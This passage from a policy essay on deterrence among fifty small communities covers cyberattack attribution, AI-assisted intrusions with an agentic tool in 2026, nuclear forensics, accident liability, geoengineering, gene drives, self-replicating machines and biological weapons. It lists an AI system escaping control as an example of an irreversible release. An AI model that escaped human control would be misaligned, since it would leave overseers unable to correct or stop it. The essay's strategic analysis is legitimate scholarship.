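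These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Nobody has measured whether North Korea's hacking led Russia to attack more than it otherwise would have. The Olympic false flag also failed, because American officials blamed Russia within weeks. But successful false flags are harder to find, since they would still be recorded as another party's attacks.

A false flag could also start a war between two other parties, like the catalytic nuclear war that Rowen feared. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted the United States and China to fight would have "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it". The model does not cover such a war, because one party is always the defender and cannot attack. Among fifty communities, each would be both an attacker and a defender. If B attacks A and A retaliates against C by mistake, C may strike back at A. The fighting may also stop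 there, because C does not know who struck it and does nothing.

### When better evidence backfires

If poor attribution weakens deterrence, hiring better investigators seems the obvious remedy. Baliga and colleagues find that several improvements do reduce attacks in their model:

- Having fewer false alarms makes each remaining alarm more incriminating.
- Detecting more attacks by one actor helps if the defender always identifies that actor correctly.
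- Detecting more attacks by everyone helps if it leaves the defender just as able to tell the attackers apart.
- Missing an attack altogether is better than detecting it without enough evidence to punish its author.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender cannot tell who launched them. In the 1998 Solar Sunrise case, American officials first suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers, but the intruders turned out to be teenagers. If the Americans could not tell teenagers from Iraqi agents, they might hesitate to respond to a real Iraqi attack. They would deter Iraq better if they never detected the teenagers, because they could then be more confident that an attack they did detect came from Iraq.

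Detecting more attacks can do harm if the additional ones are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. When it does detect one, one kind of evidence indicates a 76 per cent probability that Israel is the culprit, and another can come only from a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates in both cases.

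Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Evidence that once proved Saudi guilt no longer does, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look like Israeli ones, which lowers Iran's confidence about Israel below 75 per cent as well. In the end Iran doesn't retaliate against anyone, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

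Better identification can also backfire when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea when evidence points to North Korean servers, though that evidence is sometimes a false alarm. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and only in a quarter of their attacks. A server trace without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to act on it. In the worked example, this raises the share of opportunities at which North Korea attacks from 25 to 33 per cent.

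These results depend on the attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect. A defender that secretly improves its evidence cannot end up worse off, but the improvement cannot deter attackers who don't know about it.

### Announcing a policy in advance

After an attack, a government can no longer prevent the damage, so it weighs only the satisfaction or benefit of punishing the culprit against the harm of retaliating by mistake. Before the attack, it would also have counted the value of deterring an attack. It can hold itself to that earlier judgement by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. In the model, every potential attacker attacks less often when the defender can commit itself in this way.

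The best policy can involve retaliating less after some alarms. In one example, the defender may see ambiguous or strong evidence of an attack. Without committing to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The attacker then attacks less often, so a larger share of the ambiguous alarms are false and the defender has less reason to act on them.

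The former American official Richard Clarke and his co-author Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. The model gives a reason to doubt this policy, because attackers can choose whose territory to use. It also implies that threats should be concentrated on the suspects that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Threats are most useful against actors whose attacks are easy to trace, or who would stop if the risk were slightly higher.

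Baliga and colleagues agree on one point with the optimist who wanted a larger *L*. In their model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon never increases attacks, because the defender can still use the old one when it is unsure who attacked. Adding a milder weapon may increase attacks, since an unsure defender might use it instead of the one attackers feared. But a more destructive weapon may not deter any more attacks if the victim never has more than a suspicion and won't use the weapon on that basis. The model also leaves out the new danger that such a weapon would pose to the defender's neighbours in a pluralist order.

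### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 shows how evidence from an attack can fail to identify the attacker. Many of the attackers used ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents carry out a break-in after the user types a goal in ordinary language. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used it since at least August, some of them gaining privileged access to a system in under three hours. The attackers needed very little expertise. One campaign took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies kept spreading.

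Hackers who write their own tools may leave clues to their identity in them. ARTEX users all have the same tool, and they include both criminals and states, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. An investigator who finds ARTEX on a network therefore learns little about who put it there.

Other clues have also become less useful. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, warns that internet addresses may pass from attackers to harmless users, and that attackers can fake the text that identifies their software. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no culprits and announced no arrests. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers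 using AI-generated tools in attacks* that in August American agencies had blamed "unidentified threat actors" for probing industrial control equipment with AI-written scripts.

Skill used to narrow the list of suspects too, because only a few governments could carry out the most difficult operations. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that this advantage is shrinking. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says AI tools let attackers work faster and more cheaply but give them no new capability.

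The centre also finds that the attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Defenders can tell that someone is attacking them but not who, the same combination that weakened deterrence in the Iranian example. The number of attacks also rose. The model could explain the rise, since each new attacker gives the others more cover, but the simpler explanation is that attacks came to require few resources. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen. This is deterrence by denial, and its great advantage is that it works against attackers nobody can identify.

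Attribution still succeeds sometimes. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) contrasts two cases. In July, up to eight AI agents spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the AI-agent intrusion but did not name a source. In August, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a Chinese contractor group whose employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security. Investigators had found the culprits, so *a* in the deterrence condition was eventually high, but the group had been operating since 2018. Losing some domains is a small punishment, so *L* was tiny.

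Lee argues that attacks using Chinese AI models are harder to trace because the companies behind them, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use. If so, a victim may depend on records held in a community outside the conflict. A pluralist order that relied on deterrence might have to add to its minimal common rules a requirement that every community keep such records and hand them over.

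### Tracing a nuclear explosion

Most cyberattacks steal information or interrupt services, and investigators would try much harder to trace an attack that killed thousands. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) use the record of terrorism to argue that nobody could carry out a nuclear attack anonymously. They had in mind a government that secretly gives a bomb to terrorists to escape retaliation. They found that investigators had identified the group responsible for 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

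*States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, gives a lower attribution rate of 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks in general. *Article Review 25* (Leah 2013), a largely favourable review, puts the rate for terrorist incidents of every size at only 40 to 45 per cent. Yet even 40 per cent is more than enough to deter an attack if the victim will act on the attribution. With an *r* of 0.8, an *L* of 100 and a *G* of 5, an attack is no longer worthwhile once *a* exceeds 6.25 per cent.

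Investigators would also have to identify the government behind the terrorists. Lieber and Press think this would be easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Pakistan was the only sponsor that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. A government would also want to entrust its bomb to a group it had worked with for years, and that relationship would lead investigators to the government.

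Nuclear forensics analyses a bomb's isotopes to trace its material to a particular reactor, enrichment plant or uranium mine. American officials have often lamented its limits. Lieber and Press answer that investigators usually solve terrorist attacks with intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, and that officials who play down their own abilities tempt enemies to try an anonymous attack. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) partly supports this advice. In its game-theoretic model, a defender with imperfect attribution can sometimes deter an attacker by advertising its ability to retaliate, but in another equilibrium the advertising lures the attacker into attacking more.

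The argument is weaker if no government decided to hand over the material. Leah points out that it might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes a similar point in its title. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* therefore considers how to make governments guard their weapons better as well as how to stop them from giving any away. Even if forensics could show whose material it was, it could not show whether the owner had given it away or lost it.

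The record also comes largely from a world with a few very capable investigators. The gap between 97 and 73 per cent suggests that the victim's identity matters. A community of five thousand people would have no spies abroad and no satellites, so it might have to rely on a powerful neighbour to identify its attacker, and that neighbour might have its own reasons for naming a particular culprit.

Lieber and Press rely most on a short list of suspects, which is short partly because governments have spent decades restricting the spread of nuclear weapons. If deterrence replaced those restrictions and all fifty communities had bombs, investigators would begin with 49 suspects.

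## Accidents and releases that cannot be reversed

Suppose investigators trace a catastrophe to one of the fifty communities and find that it was an accident, caused by a failed valve or a technician who opened the wrong door. The deterrence condition, *a × r × L > G*, does not apply, because *G* is what an attacker hopes to gain and there was no attacker.

### How a threat can reach an accident

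A threat can influence only people's decisions, but these include how careful to be. Suppose a better containment system would cost a community 1 and cut the chance of an escape from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If an escape would cause the community a loss of 40, the system's expected saving is 0.01 × 40, or 0.4, which is less than it costs. Suppose the community's neighbours then threaten to inflict a further loss of 100 after any escape, with the same 0.76 chance of doing so as in the missile example. The expected saving rises to 0.01 × (40 + 76), or 1.16, so the community buys the system.

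*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys the standard economic model of this incentive in accident law. In that model, the best level of precaution minimises x + p(x)h, where *x* is the cost of precautions, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident given those precautions, and *h* is the harm. A party that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces this same sum, so it chooses the best level without anyone prescribing it, which would suit a pluralist order. But this requires that the party know the risk, be able to pay, and expect its victims to identify it as the cause.

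### Why the incentive may be too weak

Raising a penalty has no effect once it exceeds everything the offender owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company worth $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. In Shavell's model, a party liable for every accident takes no care if its assets are small enough.

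A community of five thousand people has the same limit. If its technology could kill a hundred million outsiders, and it cares only about its own members, the threat of total destruction makes it count those deaths as five thousand, one twenty-thousandth of the real number. If the accident would destroy the community anyway, the threat adds nothing. The community already has a strong reason to be careful, but that reason reflects only its own five thousand lives.

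The holder may also underestimate the risk. If the staff in the containment example believe that the new system cuts the chance of an escape from 0.02 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the neighbours would have to threaten a loss of about 13,000, rather than 100, to get them to buy it. Shavell's survey describes a worker who does not understand how dangerous a toxic waste is. The law can hold the employer responsible, because the employer knows better and can train the worker, but the fifty communities have no better-informed party above them. In organisations like those Sagan describes, staff hide mistakes to avoid blame, which would also leave their leaders too optimistic about the risk.

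Finally, the holder may expect to escape detection. If victims trace only one accident in four to its source, Shavell would make the penalty four times the harm, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this "disappearing defendant" problem from the problem of defendants who cannot pay. A larger penalty can make up for culprits who are not caught, but it has no effect on those who would already lose everything they have.

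Lawmakers can get around some of these limits. They can make a party liable only if it was careless, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care because proper care then removes the liability altogether. They can also tax the risk in advance. A firm with $100,000 cannot pay for $1 million of harm, but if the harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the firm can afford a tax of $10,000. Among communities, however, somebody would have to set the standard of care and inspect laboratories, or estimate each risk and collect the tax. Either approach requires much of the common government that deterrence was supposed to avoid.

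Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic capabilities, inability to pay is a strong argument for regulation. The best argument for relying on threats is that a community may understand its own machines better than any inspector would.

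### Why punishing accidents encourages concealment

After an accident, the community has to decide whether to tell anyone. If it reports the accident, it suffers the punishment of 100 for certain. If it keeps quiet and its neighbours have a 40 per cent chance of finding out, it expects to lose 40. To make reporting the better choice, the neighbours would have to punish a hidden accident more than two and a half times as harshly as a reported one, which they cannot do if the ordinary punishment already takes everything. While the accident stays hidden, they also lose days in which they might have contained the harm.

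Governments face a similar choice about whether to report a disease outbreak, because other countries may respond by restricting trade and travel. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a large outbreak associated with the Hajj in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. Fewer countries then reported meningitis, with the largest drop among those that had previously reported relatively few cases. Once a system for providing vaccine was in place in 1996, more of the countries that had not been reporting outbreaks began to do so.

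The vaccination rules were a precaution, but governments seem to have treated them as a penalty for honest reporting. The later rise is harder to interpret because Africa also had an exceptionally large meningitis epidemic in 1996, so some countries may simply have had more to report.

*Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* models a government with private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak, and finds that only some sanctions discourage reporting. For example, if neighbours also restrict trade with countries they suspect of hiding an outbreak, a government that stays silent may lose trade too. Governments have also allowed the World Health Organization to publish news of an outbreak without waiting for the affected country to confirm it, which makes silence less useful.

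Neighbours could also offer help and an amnesty to any community that promptly reports an accident. They would then learn of accidents sooner, but the offer would weaken the threat meant to make communities careful.

### After a release that nobody can recall

An irreversible release is the escape or use of something that spreads or persists by itself and cannot be recalled. Examples might include a pathogen leaking from a laboratory or an AI system escaping control. A threat of retaliation can help only before such a release, because retaliating afterwards does not stop the spread.

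Nuclear retaliation can also be pointless once deterrence has failed, but a nuclear war can stop. The attacker still has warheads it could hold back, and both sides have cities left to save, so threats can still influence what happens next. Waltz relied on this when he predicted that a few warheads would frighten everyone into stopping. After an irreversible release, the culprit could not stop the harm even if it wanted to.

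Retaliation might also make matters worse for the victim. The people who built the released technology may know how it spreads and how to stop it, and bombing them would destroy that knowledge. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a victim always gets some benefit from punishing the true culprit. After a release like this, punishment may do the victim more harm than good, so *r* could be low even if everyone knows who was responsible.

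Waltz's reply that no attacker can safely rely on its victim's good sense is still fair when the release was deliberate. But if the culprit has the only remedy, it can trade that remedy for immunity, and anyone who foresees this bargain has less reason to fear retaliation.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, most likely with particles that aircraft release into the stratosphere. It would affect everyone, yet one powerful country might be able to do it alone. If cooling is cheap, the country that wants the most of it sets the temperature for all the others, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the free-driver problem.

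*Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) asks whether other countries could deter a free driver by threatening to cancel the cooling, a response it calls counter-geoengineering. A country might release a warming agent, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas, or neutralise the particles, perhaps by making them clump together and fall sooner. The threat is closer to deterrence by denial than to punishment, because it removes the gain from cooling.

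In their game, country A decides whether to geoengineer, and country B sees the decision and chooses whether to counter it. The result follows from three assumptions:

- A would gain from geoengineering if B left it alone.
- B would rather counter the cooling than put up with it.
- Both would rather have no intervention than two that work against each other.

A knows B's preferences, so it can predict that B will counter any cooling and leave A worse off than if A had done nothing. A therefore does not start cooling, so B effectively has a veto.

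B's threat to counter the geoengineering is believable only if doing so costs less than the damage B expects from the cooling, has tolerable side effects, and wears off about as fast as the geoengineering. Sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, fails the last requirement because it stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years. Parker and colleagues compare its large-scale use to an irreversible "doomsday device". They also warn that a single country could use its veto to extort concessions from nearly all the others. If two countries misjudged each other's resolve, each might keep escalating in the hope that the other would back down.

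*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) changed two features of the game. Countries choose how much to cool or warm the planet, and they choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice. Each country's damage grows with the square of the distance from its preferred temperature, and its costs grow with the square of its own intervention. If the countries disagree enough, counter-geoengineering replaces the free-driver outcome with a "climate clash", in which one country cools while the other warms.

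Their formulas and cost estimates show how wasteful a clash could be. Suppose country A wants 3.1°C of cooling, country B wants 1.1°C, and they do not cooperate. If countries can only cool the planet, A cools it by about 2.1°C and B does nothing. If B can also warm it, A cools it by 3.0°C and B warms it by 1.3°C. Together they pay for 4.3°C of intervention to get 1.7°C of cooling, and both end up worse off than when they could only cool.

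The prospect of a clash may lead countries to sign a treaty first, agreeing either on the amount of cooling that is best for them jointly or on a moratorium. A free driver never accepts a moratorium when nobody can counter its cooling, but it may accept one to avoid a clash. This is not always an improvement, because a moratorium leaves the planet overheated. On the same estimates, if the two preferred temperatures are between about 3.6 and 5.8 degrees apart, the countries agree to a moratorium and are worse off in total than if counter-geoengineering did not exist.

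Heyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with seven countries, one of which wanted much more cooling than the rest. They assumed that countries know exactly how the technology works and cannot pay each other to cooperate, so the numbers are only a rough guide. In their model, the threat helps most by bringing countries to a binding agreement, such as a moratorium, which is itself a global restriction.

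Solar geoengineering is also easier to stop than most dangers on this scale. No single flight changes the climate noticeably, so governments would have months or years to negotiate, and the cooling fades if the flights end. Ending them suddenly is dangerous, however, because the greenhouse gases would still be in the atmosphere. Carbon Brief's *Solar geoengineering* describes a study that found temperatures could then change up to four times as fast as they do under climate change itself. Parker considers this danger overstated, and reducing the flights gradually would avoid the jump in temperature.

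### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that parents pass to nearly all their offspring, whereas an ordinary gene variant on one of a parent's two matching chromosomes is inherited by about half. In the best-known design, the drive carries the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts the matching chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome.

With a perfect gene drive, an animal is free of the drive only if both its parents were. If 99 per cent of a population is free of it, the share in the next generation is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98 per cent, and the share is squared again in each later generation. After eight generations about 8 per cent are free of it, and after nine less than 1 per cent. Real drives spread less smoothly, because they may weaken their carriers and some animals become resistant. Even so, in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London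 used one to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within eleven generations.

A community that was losing children to malaria might release such a drive without asking anyone, and mosquitoes would carry it across the border. Neighbours who objected could punish the community but could not restore the original mosquito population. Similarly, after New Zealand's government refused in 1997 to allow the import of a virus that kills rabbits, farmers smuggled it in and spread it. Once it had taken hold, the government made its use legal. The same virus had escaped from an island trial to the Australian mainland two years earlier.

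Biologists have proposed several ways to reverse or limit a gene drive. A second drive could overwrite the first, but this would leave some edited DNA behind and require releasing another drive that spreads. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next one spread, and it loses them one by one until it stops. A threshold drive spreads only if its carriers make up more than a certain share of the population, so people could remove it by releasing enough ordinary animals.

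These safeguards work only if the maker chooses a self-limiting design or somebody has a countermeasure ready, and a countermeasure cannot spread through a species that has already died out. Threats could still help by persuading a community to choose the self-limiting design. Most gene drives would fall well short of a catastrophic capability, since they would mainly harm ecosystems, and a drive in a species that breeds as slowly as humans would take centuries to spread.

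### Self-replicating machines

Deterrence would be harder with a machine that could copy itself. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) discusses assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. Gubrud's argument is speculative, and he wrote that "no one is even close" to building an assembler.

Gubrud suggests that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind, and outnumbered 16 to 1 until the rival ran short of materials or energy. Each side would therefore want to start building as soon as it suspected the other had, and the side that was ahead would want to strike before the other caught up.

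Waltz thought arms races were pointless because a few hidden weapons are enough to deter an attack. Gubrud replies that a side with a large enough lead might be able to find and destroy the hidden weapons too, for example by filling the oceans with tiny sensors that could locate any submarine. He expects deterrence to become obsolete. He proposes intrusive inspection and eventually a single global security system, under which nations would keep their local laws and customs.

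Gubrud's argument has weak points, some of which he admits. He expects nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines are very refined, and a country that had fallen behind could build more nuclear weapons. He also doubts that any country will gain a decisive lead, but thinks the fear of one would be enough to start the race. The fifteen-minute figure is a guess, and a slower machine would give rivals more time to respond. He adds that a factory run entirely by AI could also copy itself, though probably much more slowly.

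Self-replicating machines could also cause an accident. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the well-known fear that tiny robots able to survive in nature could rapidly convert their surroundings into copies of themselves. The robots would have to be able to use whatever material they found. Gubrud expects early assemblers to need special ingredients and perhaps vats of fluid, so they would stop copying themselves soon after leaving the factory. Neighbours would have to inspect the design to know which kind a community was building.

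### Three questions to ask of a technology

Three questions help to show how much deterrence can do about a particular technology:

- **Is the harm chosen?** If it is, a threat can change the choice. If it is not, a threat can only encourage care, and may also encourage concealment.
- **Can anyone stop it once it has begun?** If so, threats and bargaining remain useful after the first harm. If not, a single failure may be final.
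- **Does it also strike whoever released it?** If so, the holder has a reason for restraint even without a threat, but its neighbours have less left to threaten.

| | Chosen? | Stoppable? | Strikes the releaser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile attack | Usually | Both sides can stop firing | Mainly through retaliation |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes, apart from side effects | Yes, preferably gradually | Yes, but it may count the effect as a benefit |
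| Gene drive | Either chosen or accidental | Perhaps, with a suitable design or countermeasure | Yes, if the species lives there |
| Escaped self-replicating machines | Probably not | Unknown | Probably |

The third question can mislead if the holder does not see the danger or does not mind it. A harm that strikes everyone should frighten most rulers even without threats from their neighbours. But it would not frighten Torres's imagined colony that wants to end all suffering, or a laboratory whose staff are sure that nothing can escape.

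## Pathogens

A biological weapon uses a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) or a poison made by a living thing. If people in one of the fifty communities suddenly fall ill, they may not know whether a neighbouring community attacked them, a laboratory had an accident, or the disease arose naturally.

Deterrence depends heavily on whether the disease is contagious. Anthrax almost never spreads from person to person, so an attack harms roughly the people directly exposed, and the attacker can stay safe at home. Smallpox is contagious, so releasing it could be irreversible and would put the attacker's own population at risk.

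### Why secret weapons make poor deterrents

Biological weapons might look ideal for a pluralist order because communities too poor to build a nuclear bomb could use them as a deterrent. They cost much less than nuclear weapons and, under the right conditions, could kill as many people. The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that they let even small states deter threats to their vital interests and keep great powers from intervening. Since more states could acquire them, she expected this "biological revolution" to change world politics more than nuclear weapons had.

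Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, accepts that biological weapons can be as deadly as Martin says, but thinks a state that has suffered a surprise attack could not rely on them for retaliation. Experts can calculate what a nuclear warhead will do to a city, but the effects of a biological weapon take days to appear and vary with the weather and the victims' response. Few people have experience of using one, and nobody could test one realistically without experimenting on human beings. An attacker can wait for favourable conditions, but a state striking back may not be able to choose the time or place.

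The other side can also protect itself. Vaccines, drugs, masks and air filters can all limit the harm from a disease, whereas nothing shields a city from a nuclear explosion. In December 2002, while preparing to invade Iraq, the United States began a campaign to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers and health workers against smallpox. It vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 health workers it had planned to reach.

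These defences create a dilemma for anyone who wants to use a biological weapon as a deterrent. A secret weapon doesn't deter an aggressor, but revealing it lets the aggressor prepare. Suppose a biological counter-attack would inflict a loss of 100 on an unprepared aggressor, but only 5 on one with vaccines and masks. With the same 0.76 chance of retaliation as in the missile example, preparing reduces the aggressor's expected loss from 76 to 3.8, which is less than its gain of 5.

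Koblentz describes two governments that relied on secret weapons for deterrence. North Korea reportedly behaved more aggressively in the late 1960s because its leaders thought their new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response, but the Americans didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein authorised his officers to fire chemical and biological warheads in the Gulf War. Israel and the United States learned of this plan only in 1995, so it could not have deterred them.

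A community cannot count on keeping a biological weapons programme secret. Senior insiders defected from the Soviet programme in 1989 and 1992, and from the Iraqi one in 1995. Waltz pointed out that a hidden missile is still dangerous after the enemy learns that it exists, but a biological weapon may lose much of its value once the enemy knows which disease to prepare for.

A community could try to escape the dilemma by announcing that it had a biological weapon without naming the disease. Most vaccines work against only one disease, so the announcement would not help an enemy much. Israel has done something similar with nuclear weapons. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, notes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) that Israel's arsenal deters because people believe it exists, though Israel has never openly admitted to having it. But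 everyone knows roughly what a nuclear bomb does, while an unnamed disease is easy to dismiss as a bluff. The community would also be admitting that it had a weapon banned by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

Koblentz accepts that biological weapons might deter attacks with similar weapons or strengthen a state's general deterrent. He thinks they suit aggressors better, because an aggressor can choose when to attack and protect its own side beforehand. He borrows the phrase "fit only for attack" from a nineteenth-century newspaper, which used it to describe sword canes and daggers.

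### When the disease can reach its user

The bioethicists Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, writing in the same Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, think the most contagious weapons may deter their own use. The worst pathogens that scientists might engineer would spread so easily that they would probably come back to the country that released them, so no government that cared about its citizens, or even just its leaders, could sensibly use one. If every government understood this, nobody would believe a threat to release such a pathogen, and an arms race would be pointless. Curran and Eyal therefore propose that international bodies explain this to every government, which would cost very little.

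Unlike the threat of retaliation, this restraint works even if nobody can identify the attacker. It adds a separate loss to the deterrence condition, *S*, for the harm that the disease does to the attacker's own side:

**a × r × L + S > G**

In the computer network example, the expected loss from retaliation was 4, less than the gain of 5. If the attacker also expects to lose 10 to the disease (*S*), the total loss is 14, and the attack is not worthwhile. But a vaccine that prevented 97 per cent of the harm to the attacker's side would reduce *S* to 0.3 and the total to 4.3, making the attack worthwhile again.

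Curran and Eyal discuss a vaccine that protects 97 per cent of a population. They answer that the other 3 per cent might still die, and that no government could easily give everyone a highly effective vaccine in secret. They concede that beyond a certain point better vaccines make an attack more tempting, and that a rich country or a remote island might also feel safe. Their answer is weaker for small communities, because vaccinating five thousand people in secret is much easier than vaccinating fifty million, and a fanatical leader might accept 150 deaths.

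History gives their argument some support. Pilch and Pomper (2020), in *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*, describe a Japanese attack on the Chinese city of Changteh in 1941, apparently with cholera, that infected nearly 10,000 of Japan's own soldiers and killed 1,700. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". But according to Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, Nixon also thought the weapons had little military value and hoped that giving them up would soften criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

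The Soviet Union is a harder case for Curran and Eyal, because by 1970 it had turned smallpox and plague into weapons despite the danger to its own people. It never used them in war, which fits the argument, but an accident could still have killed people.

The risk of self-harm also does nothing to restrain a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which expected most of humanity to die. Curran and Eyal point out that a ruler willing to lose his own citizens to a plague is unlikely to fear any lesser punishment. So where the risk of self-harm fails to deter an attacker, threats from the neighbours would add little, unless the attacker believed that a vaccine would protect its people. The neighbours also could not sensibly threaten to retaliate with a contagious disease, since it might spread to all the uninvolved communities.

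### Weapons programmes inside ordinary laboratories

A community that makes vaccines needs much of the same staff and equipment as one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union hid a large part of its weapons programme in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes. After one of its directors defected in 1989, British and American intelligence doubled their estimates of how many Soviet facilities were involved.

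Secrecy can even keep a government from controlling its own programme. In May 1990 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop developing weapons. According to Koblentz, Biopreparat's head, General Yury Kalinin, got a loophole into the order and then withheld the order from the institutes' directors. A foreign government that threatened Gorbachev to make him end the programme would have been threatening a man who had already tried to end it. Democracies have had the same difficulty. In 1975 a congressional investigation found that scientists at the US Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed.

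Outsiders have both overestimated and underestimated other countries' biological weapons programmes. During the Second World War, the Allies feared a German programme and rushed to create their own, although Hitler had forbidden one. They badly underestimated Japan's. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American intelligence missed Iraq's main production plant, and before the invasion of 2003 it believed Iraq had stocks that inspectors never found. A study cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection examined 44 countries suspected of pursuing such weapons since 1915. It found that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

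Frightened governments may attack without waiting for better evidence. In August 1998 the United States fired missiles at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that American officials linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some officials doubted the evidence. Koblentz reports that Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what officials would say if they spared the factory and nerve gas then killed people in the New York subway. Many people outside the government never accepted the evidence. In a pluralist order, any community with a vaccine plant could give its neighbours the same reason for a preventive attack.

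### Four investigations

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Nobody died, but *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* describes a pregnant woman and her newborn who barely survived. Health officials at first suspected that infected restaurant workers had accidentally spread the bacteria. According to a teaching case from the CDC, the American public health agency, some residents told officials they suspected a nearby religious commune of followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh.

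The investigation made little progress until September 1985, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former secretary and her associates of the poisoning, among other crimes. Police then searched the commune's laboratory. Török, Tauxe and colleagues (1997) report that a strain found there was indistinguishable from the one that had made people ill. Members had contaminated restaurant salad bars as part of a plan to keep local people from voting in a county election. Two of the organisers served less than three years in prison.

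Retaliating based on the first explanation would have punished innocent restaurant workers, while acting on the residents' suspicion would have punished the right commune without proof. The commune had its own city government and police force, much like one of the fifty communities. Nearly all of its several thousand members knew nothing about the plot, so a violent attack on it would have harmed mostly innocent people.

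The second case was an anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American officials correctly suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but they had no confirmation until 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, American and Russian scientists published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

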